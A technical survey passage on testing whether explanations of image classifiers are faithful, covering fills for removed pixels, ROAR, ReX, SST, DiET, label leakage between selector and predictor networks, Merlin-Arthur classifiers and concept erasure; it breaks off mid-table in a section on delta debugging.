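Agarwal and Nguyen compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They cut out the bird, filled the hole and checked whether Inception v3 still gave the correct label. Inception v3 labelled 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. The table adds knockoffs, a fifth fill from a separate study.

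| Fill | What it assumes | Extra cost | Birds still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Coarse shapes and colours are no evidence for a label | One blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | The average colour is neutral | None | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | The generated content is realistic and does not restore the object | A trained generator, about 0.2 s per image | 8.9% |
| Noise | The network's response to static is informative | Several draws | 4.4% |
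| Knockoffs | A model of the data can produce realistic values that reveal nothing new about the label | A trained generator, one pass per pixel | not measured |

Blurring leaves the most evidence in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole image, the score for the correct label still averaged 0.32 over 2,000 photographs.

Accuracy was lowest when noise replaced the bird. This reflects both the loss of the bird and the disturbance from a bird-shaped patch of static, and the experiment cannot separate the two, so the result does not show that noise is the best fill. The bird's outline also remained visible with blur, grey and noise. Inpainting, in which a generative network fills a hole with plausible content, removed almost as much evidence as noise and produced far more realistic images.

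The choice between the average colour and values drawn from real images may matter less. For a linear classifier, both change the score by the same amount on average. Carter and colleagues found that this roughly held for their neural networks too, and preferred the average colour because it needs only one run and always gives the same answer.

Gupta and colleagues' optimisation uses about 20,000 composites per image. Inpainting them one after another, at 0.2 seconds each, would take more than an hour.

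### When the generator restores the object

The bird experiment removed the object and kept its surroundings. Sufficiency tests usually do the reverse, and inpainting works less well in that case. Chang and colleagues introduced the inpainting approach in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). Their method, FIDO (fill-in dropout), gives every pixel a probability of being replaced. It draws masks from these probabilities, uses a generator to fill the gaps and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent.

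Agarwal and Nguyen tested DeepFill-v1, the generator that Chang and colleagues had used, on 50 bird photographs. It replaced the bird by extending the surrounding sky or branches, but when it was given only the bird and had to paint the surroundings, it put feathers and beaks in the background. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to its training, which had not prepared it to fill in the background around an isolated object. Their own method therefore tests necessity, by looking for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the label.

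Restoring the object can inflate a sufficiency test considerably. Suppose the generator completes the object in a share q of the composites, and the label always survives there. If it survives in a share p of the others, the measured rate is

q + (1 − q) · p.

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the kept pixels preserve the label on 92% of all backgrounds, but on only 20% of those without the object. The high rate is correct if backgrounds come only from images that agree with the kept pixels, and nearly all such images show the object. It would still be wrong to conclude that the network recognised the object from the kept pixels alone.

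*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) describes the corresponding problem in searches for important pixels. Unrealistic fills make too many pixels look important, because the disturbance itself changes the score. Generated fills can make too few look important, because the generator can restore what it was meant to replace, like the snow around the husky in the previous section.

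Popescu and colleagues propose using knockoffs, a tool from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a set of variables. Swapping any of the originals with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged, and the copies must add no information about the label once the originals are known. Within these limits, the copies should resemble the originals as little as possible. Popescu and colleagues generate them one pixel at a time. They set the pixel to zero, pass the image through an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs it, and keep the pixel's reconstructed value.

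They tested the idea only on MNIST. Many of the knockoff images looked like a typical example of the same digit, or like a different digit that complemented it. A typical example of the same digit can restore the evidence that the fill was meant to remove. To save time, they generated one knockoff image per digit and reused it throughout the search, so each result depends on a single fixed fill. The two conditions hold exactly only if the autoencoder models the image distribution exactly, which is much harder for photographs than for digits.

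### Retraining on damaged images

Hooker and colleagues deal with distribution shift by changing the network rather than the values that replace removed pixels. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They repeated this for several shares of removed pixels, training five networks for each.

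A test on an artificial dataset shows the error that retraining corrects. The dataset had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and the test used the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped soon after removal began, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

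Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking on photographs. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat it.

The main objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too, but the case is less clear if accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them. Removing that pixel would disable the original network, but a retrained one can use the other pixel and lose nothing. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) also warns that correlated features can mislead ROAR. Such correlations could partly explain why, in a CIFAR-10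 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy held up for three methods until they had removed 70% of the pixels.

A drop in accuracy is not conclusive either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent random pixels, where the label equals pixel 1. Some maps mark pixel 1 as important and others pixel 2, depending on the network. Maps altered to always mark pixel 1 contain no information about any network, but they get a better ROAR result because no network retrained without pixel 1 can do better than chance.

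Ordinary saliency maps show a similar effect. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, the test described in the previous section. Masks made from blurred maps remove solid areas, so neighbouring pixels can no longer make up for the loss. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% after losing a single random rectangle of the same area. ROAR therefore gives compact masks better scores for a reason unrelated to fidelity.

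ROAR also tests the removal of important pixels, which is closer to testing necessity than sufficiency. Testing an abductive explanation would require keeping the top pixels and retraining on those, and the selection could then leak the label, as it probably did on CIFAR-10. Training the original network on masked images from the start avoids switching to a different network. The next section covers methods that do this.

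### ReX and actual causality

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) presents ReX, a tool that also looks for small sufficient sets but needs only the classifier's outputs. Its definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to decide which events caused a particular outcome. A pixel is a cause of the label if masking it changes the label, possibly after masking a set of other pixels, called the witness. Masking the witness alone must leave the label unchanged.

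A pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of its smallest witness. For the four-pixel classifier on 1111 with a black mask, pixel 1's smallest witness is empty, so its responsibility is 1. Masking pixel 2 changes the classification only after pixels 3 and 4 are black, so its responsibility is 1/3. Pixels 3 and 4 also have responsibility 1/3.

Computing responsibility exactly would take too long for a photograph, so ReX approximates it:

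1. Divide the image at random into four regions.
2. Mask every combination of regions, usually with zeros, and run the classifier on each.
3. Distribute responsibility over the regions according to which combinations keep the label.
4. Divide the regions in the successful combinations into smaller ones and repeat.
5. Start again with other random divisions and combine the results into a ranking of pixels.
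6. Add pixels in order of rank until they are sufficient for the label.

On the four-pixel image, step 6 tests pixel 1, which fails, and then adds another. The final set is sufficient for the chosen mask colour but may contain unnecessary pixels.

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on ImageNet, on the VOC2012 photographs and on partly covered images. Its explanations covered about 5% of the image on average and were smaller than those of the other tools that use only a classifier's outputs. It also had the best insertion results. For one ladybug, 0.03% of the image was enough, which would be about 15 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

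They count small size as a strength, whereas Carter and colleagues treat sets of a few dozen pixels as a sign that something is wrong with the classifier. The sets may be correct in both cases, but small size alone is not evidence of fidelity, as in Suhail and colleagues' comparison on MNIST.

The causal definition covers more backgrounds than this. It requires the label to stay the same whichever pixels outside the explanation are masked and whichever keep their original values. This can differ from requiring the same label when all of them are masked at once, although Chockler and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if pixel 1 is white and pixels 2 and 3 match. On the image 111, keeping only pixel 1 gives 100, and the output stays 1. Restoring pixel 2 gives 110, and the output changes.

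The definition also assumes that pixels are causally independent. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that an object placed in front of a cat's ear does not change the cat's eye. The example justifies changing some pixels without changing others, but a mostly black image is still unlike the training data, so the objection about distribution shift remains.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use ReX on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. They also consider "complete" explanations, which must be sufficient and must change the label when removed. For the classifier x1 OR x2 on the input 11, pixel 1 is sufficient, but masking it leaves the output at 1, so the complete explanation is {1,2}.

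Neither type of explanation helps much when the classifier finds no tumour, because there is no region to point to. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask what small change would make it report one. They find the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour" and take the pixel values from its ReX explanation. They then shift the pixels inside a small rectangle of the tumour-free scan step by step towards those values until the label changes. If the label does not change, they enlarge the rectangle.

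They applied this to 560 brain images and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labelled negative. They report that the method changed the labels with smaller alterations than generative models needed. Because the method uses no generator, the result cannot reflect what a second network has learned about how tumours look, but the altered scan need not look like a real tumour. They present the method as a way to audit the classifier, since a clinician has reason to distrust one that applies the label "tumour" because of a small, harmless-looking patch.

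## Training networks to ignore what lies outside the explanation

The objection about distribution shift is much weaker if the network has seen composite images during training. Several methods therefore retrain or replace the classifier. In each training step, the program keeps part of an image, replaces the rest and penalises the network if its output changes. The trained network can explain a prediction in a fraction of a second, whereas the method of Suhail, Anand and Sethi has to train a new mask generator for every image. Their method does, however, leave the classifier unchanged.

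### Saliency guided training

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel. For ordinary networks it is often noisy, with large values scattered over the background. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, train the network to have cleaner gradients. Each step works as follows:

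1. Compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Replace the k pixels with the lowest gradients with random values, which gives the altered image x̃.
3. Run the network on both x and x̃.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss.

If t is the correct label, the loss is

−log p(t | x) + λ · KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̃)).

The second term is the same divergence that Suhail, Anand and Sethi use, computed with noise instead of zeros. It makes the higher-gradient pixels sufficient on average over random fills. The loss has no term that favors a smaller set, because the user fixes k in advance.

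A pixel can have a low gradient and still be important. If a network computes min(1, x1 + x2), both gradients are zero at x1 = x2 = 1, because a small change to either pixel leaves the output at 1. Yet replacing both pixels with uniformly random values between 0 and 1 lowers the output half the time. The penalty then discourages the network from using these pixels, so training can change what the network relies on as well as make it easier to see.

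When Ismail and colleagues blackened the highest-ranked pixels in MNIST images, accuracy fell faster for the retrained network with every gradient-based ranking method they used. This is a deletion test, so it measures necessity. For text, they replaced low-gradient words with neighbouring high-gradient ones during training and measured the sufficiency score defined earlier, where lower is better. The table gives the results for gradient maps.

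| Dataset | Ordinary training | Saliency guided training | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI (comparing sentences) | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

The improvement is clear only for film reviews. On the other two datasets, randomly chosen words were more sufficient than the words with the highest gradients, even after the special training. Ismail and colleagues suspect that cutting a sentence down to a few words disturbs the network. The training also takes longer, about 155 minutes instead of 47 for a CIFAR-10 network.

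*SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random values with an adversarial attack. It searches for the small change to the low-gradient pixels that alters the output most, and trains the network to ignore that change. It also adjusts the share of pixels it may change in each image, raising it when the label stays the same under attack and lowering it when the label changes. To test the networks, Xu and colleagues gradually randomised the lowest-ranked 20% of pixels in each image. On ImageNet, the score fell by an average of 0.085 with ordinary training, 0.042 with saliency guided training and 0.001 with SCAAT. On tissue slides, it fell more with saliency guided training (0.006) than with ordinary training (0.003). Because 80% of each image stays in place, the test provides little evidence about whether a small set of pixels would be enough.

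### Sufficient subset training

Unlike these two methods, sufficient subset training (SST) trains a network to output a set of pixels together with the label. Bassan and colleagues propose it in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, partly because finding a minimum-size sufficient set is NP-complete even for a single fixed fill. SST avoids that search, but it does not guarantee that the set is as small as possible, or even sufficient.

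The network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One gives the label scores, and the other gives a value h_i between 0 and 1 for each pixel i. The explanation S contains the pixels whose value is at least 0.5. Each training step runs the network twice:

1. The first pass takes the original image x and produces a predicted label y and a set S.
2. The program keeps the pixels in S and fills in the others, which gives the composite x̃.
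3. The second pass takes x̃ and produces new label scores.
4. The program computes the loss from both passes and adjusts all the weights.

The loss has three terms,

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card,

with L_pred = −log p(t | x), L_faith = −log p(y | x̃) and L_card = Σ h_i.

The prediction loss L_pred rewards the network for giving the full image its correct label t. The faithfulness loss L_faith rewards it for giving the composite the same label as the full image, and the cardinality loss L_card keeps the set small. All three are necessary. The network could keep the whole image if there were no cardinality loss, and without the prediction loss it could give every image the same label and keep nothing.

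L_faith with a random fill is the abductive robustness loss. In Suhail, Anand and Sethi's method, only a better mask can lower it. SST also changes the classifier's weights, so the loss can fall because the classifier learns to recognise the label from whatever pixels the mask keeps.

Bassan and colleagues use three kinds of fill, each corresponding to a reading of sufficiency in the first section. Baseline masking uses one fixed fill, such as black, and probabilistic masking draws the fill at random. Robust masking runs a ten-step adversarial attack to look for the most harmful change of up to 0.12 per background pixel. An attack can miss a change that a verifier would find, so an explanation that survives it is not proven sufficient.

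The table compares robust masking with three methods that explain an already trained network. Gradient search is the mask optimisation from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Size is the average share of pixels kept, and faithfulness is the share of test images whose label stayed the same under the attack.

| Method | MNIST: size, faithfulness | CIFAR-10: size, faithfulness | ImageNet: size, faithfulness | Seconds per ImageNet image |
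|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% | 119 |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.2%, 77.3% | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 79.0%, 90.9% | 267 |
| SST | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.5%, 80.9% | about 0.0001 |

SST produced the smallest and most faithful sets only on MNIST. On ImageNet, nearly one in five of its explanations failed. Its clearest advantage is how quickly it generates explanations, although training on ImageNet took 80 hours instead of 21. Compared with Anchors, it saves enough time to make up for the extra 59 hours after about 1,800 explanations.

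Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Bassan and colleagues say that smaller weights on the two explanation losses would preserve accuracy but might make the explanations worse. Stronger attacks during training worsen this trade-off. On CIFAR-10, when the attack could change pixels by up to 0.5, accuracy was 14 points lower than with ordinary training and faithfulness was only 68%.

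The comparison of faithfulness is not quite fair, because an SST network is trained to resist the attack used in the test, while the other three methods explained networks with ordinary training. If the SST network resisted changes of 0.12 at every pixel, its label would stay the same even with no pixels fixed, so the explanation would not be the reason. One could check this by repeating the attack on the SST network with random sets of pixels fixed, each the same size as the explanation it replaces.

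Other results suggest that the kept pixels often matter little. The MNIST explanations contain only about 11 pixels. The predicted label stayed the same in 99% of cases when the other pixels changed slightly, but in only 12% when they turned black, which is hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The network's predictions evidently still depended on the rest of the digit. On ImageNet, training with random noise of up to 0.12 instead of an attack produced explanations about one-sixth the size, with almost the same faithfulness (80.1%).

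Bassan and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with fills that erase the background completely. The table shows each network's results on the kind of fill it was trained on.

| Fill | Pixels kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, changes up to 0.12 | 13.0% | 90.4% |
| Random noise, changes up to 0.12 | 9.4% | 87.9% |
| All zeros | 50.8% | 89.8% |
| Random noise over the full range | 50.8% | 16.0% |

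With full-range noise, the method kept half of the image, but the predicted label still changed five times out of six. The pixels in the two sets of about 50% may also have been selected arbitrarily. In an MNIST experiment, the explanation size approached 50% as the weight of the cardinality loss approached zero. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the random initial weights, which put about half of the pixels above the threshold and then barely changed. An arbitrary half was probably enough to preserve the label. Such a set can be sufficient for the network, but its sufficiency doesn't show that the other half contained less evidence.

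The text experiments replace words completely. On film reviews, with the mask token as the fill, SST kept 29% of the tokens and preserved the label in 98% of cases. SIS kept 23% and preserved the label about as often. On SNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, SST kept 39% and preserved the label in 96% of cases, while SIS kept 13% and preserved it in 49%. With random tokens as the fill, SST had to keep about half of the text. Accuracy fell by less than one point in all these tests. SST therefore works much better with complete replacement in text than with full-range noise in photographs, but its explanations are long.

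### Distractor erasure tuning

An SST explanation describes the network that SST trained. Someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use needs a retrained network that still behaves like the original. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) therefore introduces distractor erasure tuning (DiET), which adapts a copy, f_v, of a trained network, f_b.

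Their definition of an explanation makes the fill explicit. For a tolerance ε and a distribution Q of fills, an (ε, Q)-feature attribution is the binary mask m with the fewest kept pixels such that

E‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε, where x̃ is the composite image with a fill drawn from Q.

Here f(x) is the list of scores for all labels, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. The condition applies to an average over fills, as a limit on expected distortion does, but it covers every label and does not square the changes.

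The fill distribution Q affects how small the mask can be. If a classifier distinguishes cows from camels and a grey sky disrupts its predictions, the mask has to include the sky, even though the sky carries no information about the animal. One could look for a fill that avoids this disruption, but DiET instead fixes Q and changes the network until that fill no longer disrupts its predictions. Bhalla and colleagues call a network Q-robust if no other fill distribution would give smaller masks on average.

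The masks of a Q-robust network provably recover the "signal", the smallest part of each image that contains all the information about the label and leaves none in the rest. The proof assumes that the network outputs the true probability of each label and that the signal contains no redundancy. Photographs rarely satisfy the second assumption, since either ear may be enough to recognise a cat.

In practice, DiET starts with masks that keep everything and alternates between two steps. With the network fixed, it adjusts the mask of each training image to minimise

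‖m‖₁ + λ₁ · ‖f_v(x) − f_v(x̃)‖₁.

It then rounds the masks to zeros and ones, removing more pixels in each round. With the masks fixed, it adjusts the network to minimise

‖f_v(x) − f_v(x̃)‖₁ + λ₂ · ‖f_b(x) − f_v(x)‖₁.

The last term penalises differences from the original network. In the experiments, each fill is a uniform colour drawn from a normal distribution around the dataset's average colour.

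The adapted network gave the same label as the original on 99.6% of images from a harder version of MNIST, 100% of a set of chest X-rays and 99.5% of a set of celebrity portraits. When the adapted network was given only the masked images, agreement was still at least 97.5%. This is good evidence that retraining doesn't spoil the classifier, at least on these tasks with few labels.

The adapted network can give the same labels as the original but use different evidence. Suppose two binary pixels, x1 and x2, always have the same value in the data. The original network computes x1 AND x2, and the adapted one uses only x1. They agree on every image in the dataset, but when both pixels are 1, x1 alone is sufficient for the adapted network's prediction and not for the original's.

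The X-ray experiment tests this more directly, because Bhalla and colleagues knew what the original network used. They had added a faint patch of noise to the images without pneumonia. When they moved the patch to the images with pneumonia, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. DiET's masks had an average overlap of 0.82 with the patch, compared with 0.53 for the best of the gradient-based methods they tested on the original network. Here, the explanation of the adapted network also correctly described the original. A patch that completely determines the label is an easy case, though, because the network has no other evidence to switch to.

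DiET requires access to the original network's weights and training data, though it may not need the full training set. On the harder MNIST, 1,500 unlabelled images gave nearly the same results as the full set until the test removed more than 95% of the pixels.

### A code in the mask

When a selector network chooses pixels and a predictor network predicts the label from them, training both together can lead the selector to encode the label in its choice of pixels. Suppose the task is to tell a 3 from an 8, and removed pixels are filled with black. The selector could keep one white pixel near the top for every 3 and one near the bottom for every 8, and the predictor would learn to infer the label from the pixel's position. The explanation would be tiny and preserve the label, but the pixel would contain almost no evidence, since both digits have white pixels in both places.

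Researchers call this collusion or leakage. It goes further than the mask-shape problem in the section on random photographs, because the mask there had to resemble something a fixed classifier already recognised, whereas here any signal will do. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that such pairs of networks may not explain themselves faithfully. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) gives a test in which a selector leaks the label if knowing that it chose the features changes the label's probability. In the example, a white pixel near the top is weak evidence of the digit, but the fact that the selector chose it reveals the digit.

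*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) measures a related leak on artificial data with 11 features. The sign of feature 11 determines which of the other features affect the label, so every correct explanation has to include it. But if dropped features are filled with zero, the selector can drop feature 11 when it is positive and keep it when it is negative. The predictor learns that exactly zero in feature 11 means the original value was positive, and loses no accuracy. Since half of the values are positive, feature 11 is then missing from half of the explanations.

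| Method | Fill for dropped features | Explanations that include feature 11 |
|---|---|---|
| INVASE | Zero | about 51% |
| L2X | Zero | about 58% |
| REAL-x | Zero, with separate training | 100% |
| Hide&Seek | Random values from the data | 100% |

REAL-x prevents the code by training the predictor first, on randomly chosen masks, and the selector afterwards. The predictor therefore cannot learn patterns in the selector's choices, but it has to handle an enormous number of possible masks. Hide&Seek trains both networks together and replaces dropped values with random ones from the same feature. A replaced value of feature 11 looks like any other value of feature 11, so the predictor cannot detect the replacement.

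Ellinson and colleagues prove that no leak is possible if masks are binary and the replacement values are drawn from their distribution conditional on the kept features. Their method instead uses masks with intermediate values and draws each feature independently, because the conditional distribution is hard to model. Feature 11 still appeared in over 99.4% of explanations when they made the features correlated.

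This result may not carry over to photographs. Drawing each pixel independently produces static, which stands out from the smooth areas around it. The outline of the mask therefore remains visible, and a predictor could still learn to use it.

SST is open to the same objection, especially with a fixed fill, because the same hidden layers choose the pixels and predict the label. With a black fill, its explanations kept 24% of an MNIST image. An efficient code for ten digits would need only a few pixels, so the network evidently did not learn one, or did not rely on it. The mask could still carry some information about the label, and the experiments do not measure how much.

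### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Another way to prevent collusion is to add a second selector that exploits any code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three components, with names from the theory of interactive proofs. Arthur is a classifier that receives only part of an image, with the remaining pixels set to a fixed or random value. The first selector, Merlin, chooses parts from which Arthur can predict the correct class. The second, Morgana, chooses parts that lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur receives no information about which selector chose the part, and can answer "Don't know!".

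Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every photograph shows both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could use the sea as a code for boats and the sky for islands. Morgana can then select the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Training penalises Arthur for this mistake, so it learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. Merlin can now succeed only by selecting the boat or the island itself.

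The guarantee depends on two error rates that one can measure on test images. In each class, Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's parts with probability at least 1 − ε_c (completeness), and Morgana produces the wrong class with probability at most ε_s (soundness). Gupta and colleagues apply the same terms to a saliency map's scores instead of error rates. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

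precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B).

Precision is the average probability that another image containing the same part belongs to the same class. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α is Morgana's success rate at finding a convincing part where one exists, divided by Merlin's, and κ measures a kind of correlation in the data that can weaken the guarantee. If both error rates are 5% and B, α and κ are all 1, the precision is at least 90%. Raising κ to 6 or lowering α to one-sixth reduces this guaranteed minimum to 71%.

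An artificial dataset shows why κ matters. Class A has six images with one fish each, all different, and one image with six fruits. Class B has six images with one of those fruits each, and one image with all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class, and its precision is 1/2. Merlin can still select a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur will be right on 12 of the 14 images. Morgana can exploit this convention only on the two images with six objects. κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of only 36%, which is consistent with the true value of 1/2.

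Nobody knows how to compute κ for real datasets. It is at most the number of parts that Merlin could choose from an image, but if a part can be any set of pixels, this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the bound is useless. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ stays small and that Morgana is about as capable as Merlin. They conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a misleading group of parts like the fish, even if a dataset contained one.

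The assumption was tested on pairs of MNIST digits, where several images contain the same small part, so precision could be estimated directly. The guarantee computed under the assumption was always below the measured precision, close to it for larger masks but far below it for very small ones. This supports the assumption for simple images of two digits, but the same check would not work for photographs, which almost never share exactly the same pixels.

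The precision concerns the true class of real images that contain the selected part. It doesn't guarantee that Arthur's answer would stay the same against every background, which a strict abductive explanation requires. Like SST, the method explains a new classifier, and Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary classifiers can be more accurate and easier to train.

In their experiment with census data, they trained Arthur to accept only men and let Merlin show one feature, with a penalty for showing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the explanation didn't reveal Arthur's discrimination. With Morgana, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty. When the penalty was increased with Morgana still present, Merlin stopped showing "sex", but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

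For this experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the data. When they left these features in, Merlin could use them to indicate a person's sex. Morgana cannot prevent this, because both features are correlated with sex and so are not an arbitrary code. An auditor would have to decide whether a decision based on them counts as discrimination.

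## Keeping concepts, patches or feature maps instead of pixels

People often cannot interpret a sufficient set of pixels, and finding one among thousands of pixels takes many runs of the classifier. Several recent methods therefore search for small sufficient sets of larger units, such as named concepts, parts of a network's internal representation or regions of a 3D shape. Each method needs its own way of changing the units outside the explanation, because a concept like "forest" has no obvious neutral value, such as grey for a pixel.

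### Finding and erasing concepts

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain predictions with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They split the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector called an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a label. They represent each concept as a direction in the embedding space. To find these directions without labelled images, they use CLIP, a model that places images and matching captions close together in a shared space. For each concept, they average CLIP's embeddings of dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a harbour". Two linear maps translate between the classifier's embeddings and CLIP's.

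The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it can be negative. Erasing a concept should set its strength to zero and leave the other concepts alone. One of the three erasure methods, Ortho, computes the closest embedding r that meets these requirements, measured by dot products:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t).

Here z is the original embedding, the columns of C are the concept vectors, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G = CᵀC. The vector t contains the target scores, which are 0 for erased concepts and the original dot products for the others.

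Erasing a concept is difficult because concepts overlap. Suppose "harbour" has the vector (1, 0), "boat" has (0.6, 0.8), and the image embedding is (3, 4). The harbour score is then 3 and the boat score is 5. Subtracting the boat component, 5 · (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0, 0), which also erases the harbour. Ortho returns (3, −2.25), which keeps the harbour score at 3 and sets the boat score to 0. But the second coordinate has changed sign, and perhaps no photograph has such an embedding. The objection about distribution shift therefore applies to concepts as well as pixels.

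### One erasure in place of all

A concept-based abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set of concepts that preserves the label no matter which of the other concepts are erased. The definition covers erasing concepts but not strengthening them, so {forest} can explain the label "deer" even if adding a truck to the image would change the label.

Content that the vocabulary does not name also stays in the embedding. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and the vocabularies have 150 to 300 words. Ortho changes an embedding only within the span of the concept vectors, so at least 212 dimensions keep their original content. The concept "forest" is therefore sufficient only together with this unchanged content. The unchanged content is not sufficient by itself for the images studied, because Canizales and colleagues exclude images that keep their label when the whole vocabulary is erased.

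If an explanation keeps ten of 300 concepts, the other 290 can be kept or erased in 2²⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues run the head on only one combination, with all 290 erased. This is enough if the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original label to another.

To test this assumption, they took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images in each group and restored up to ten other concepts, one at a time. The label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the group, with an average of 78% over eight groups. They took these rates to support a probabilistic version of the claim. That is reasonable at 99%, but every failed check shows that an explanation does not meet the definition. Nearly half of the checks failed for satellite images of rivers that the classifier had mistaken for cropland. The method thus tests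 sufficiency with only one replacement and relies on the assumption that it holds for the others.

Contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the label, depend less on the monotonicity assumption. If erasing part of a set already changes the label, that part is a smaller contrastive set, so for a minimal set one only has to test erasing all its concepts together. However, the procedure for shrinking a set tries only single removals, so without monotonicity the result may be only locally minimal.

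### One explanation for many images

Canizales and colleagues want to explain a "behaviour", such as all the trucks that a classifier fails to recognise. They use three search procedures:

- NaiveEnum tries every single concept and then every pair, and never extends a set that already works.
- XpEnum uses the hitting-set duality from the section on logical solvers to find abductive and contrastive explanations together.
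- XpSatEnum takes every explanation that XpEnum found for any image in the group and tests it on all the others.

They then count how many images each explanation applies to, treating a concept with positive strength and the same concept with negative strength as different. To find a few explanations that cover the group, they repeatedly pick the one that applies to the most images not yet covered.

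They tested CLIP itself and two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. The searches often found hundreds of explanations per image, and more than 10,000 for lakes that VGG19 had mistaken for pasture. Yet in each of the four groups they analysed in detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones.

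Covering a group is easier when each image has hundreds of explanations to choose from. But when Canizales and colleagues mixed images from several groups, single explanations covered a much smaller share of the images, so the explanations reflect something specific to each group.

Some of the most common explanations are strange. For cropland images that CLIP labelled correctly, {fairy} and {coal} were among the five most common, and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues regard such cases as signs that the classifier relies on irrelevant concepts. Alternatively, the vector for "fairy" may also point towards a colour or texture found in fields.

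Their own checks do not rule out this second reading. They trained separate linear detectors for a few concepts to check whether an erased concept was gone. After they erased "horns", the detector's score for ResNet18 fell only from 0.65 to 0.42. They describe the test images as showing wings but no horns, yet on the original embeddings the horn detector scored 0.77 and the wing detector 0.11. Unless the two labels were swapped, these detectors do not measure the concepts they are named after.

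### Delta debugging over feature maps and patches

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) builds explanations from unnamed units. For convolutional networks, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each a small grid showing where the network detected some pattern. For vision transformers, they are 196 patch tokens, vectors that each began as a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The method sets all units outside the explanation to zero and requires the top label to stay the same, so it also checks sufficiency with one replacement.

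Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a natural choice because it means the absence of activation. This is convincing for feature maps that come out of a ReLU, where zeros are common, but less so for patch tokens, because a transformer would hardly ever produce an all-zero token.

Their search uses delta debugging, which programmers developed to cut an input that crashes a program down to the parts that cause the crash. The algorithm splits the units into two groups and tries to drop each group. If it can drop one, it starts again with the remaining units. Otherwise, it splits the units into smaller groups and tries again. The table shows an example with eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 are needed.

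| Units left | Groups the algorithm tries to drop | Result |
|---|---|---|
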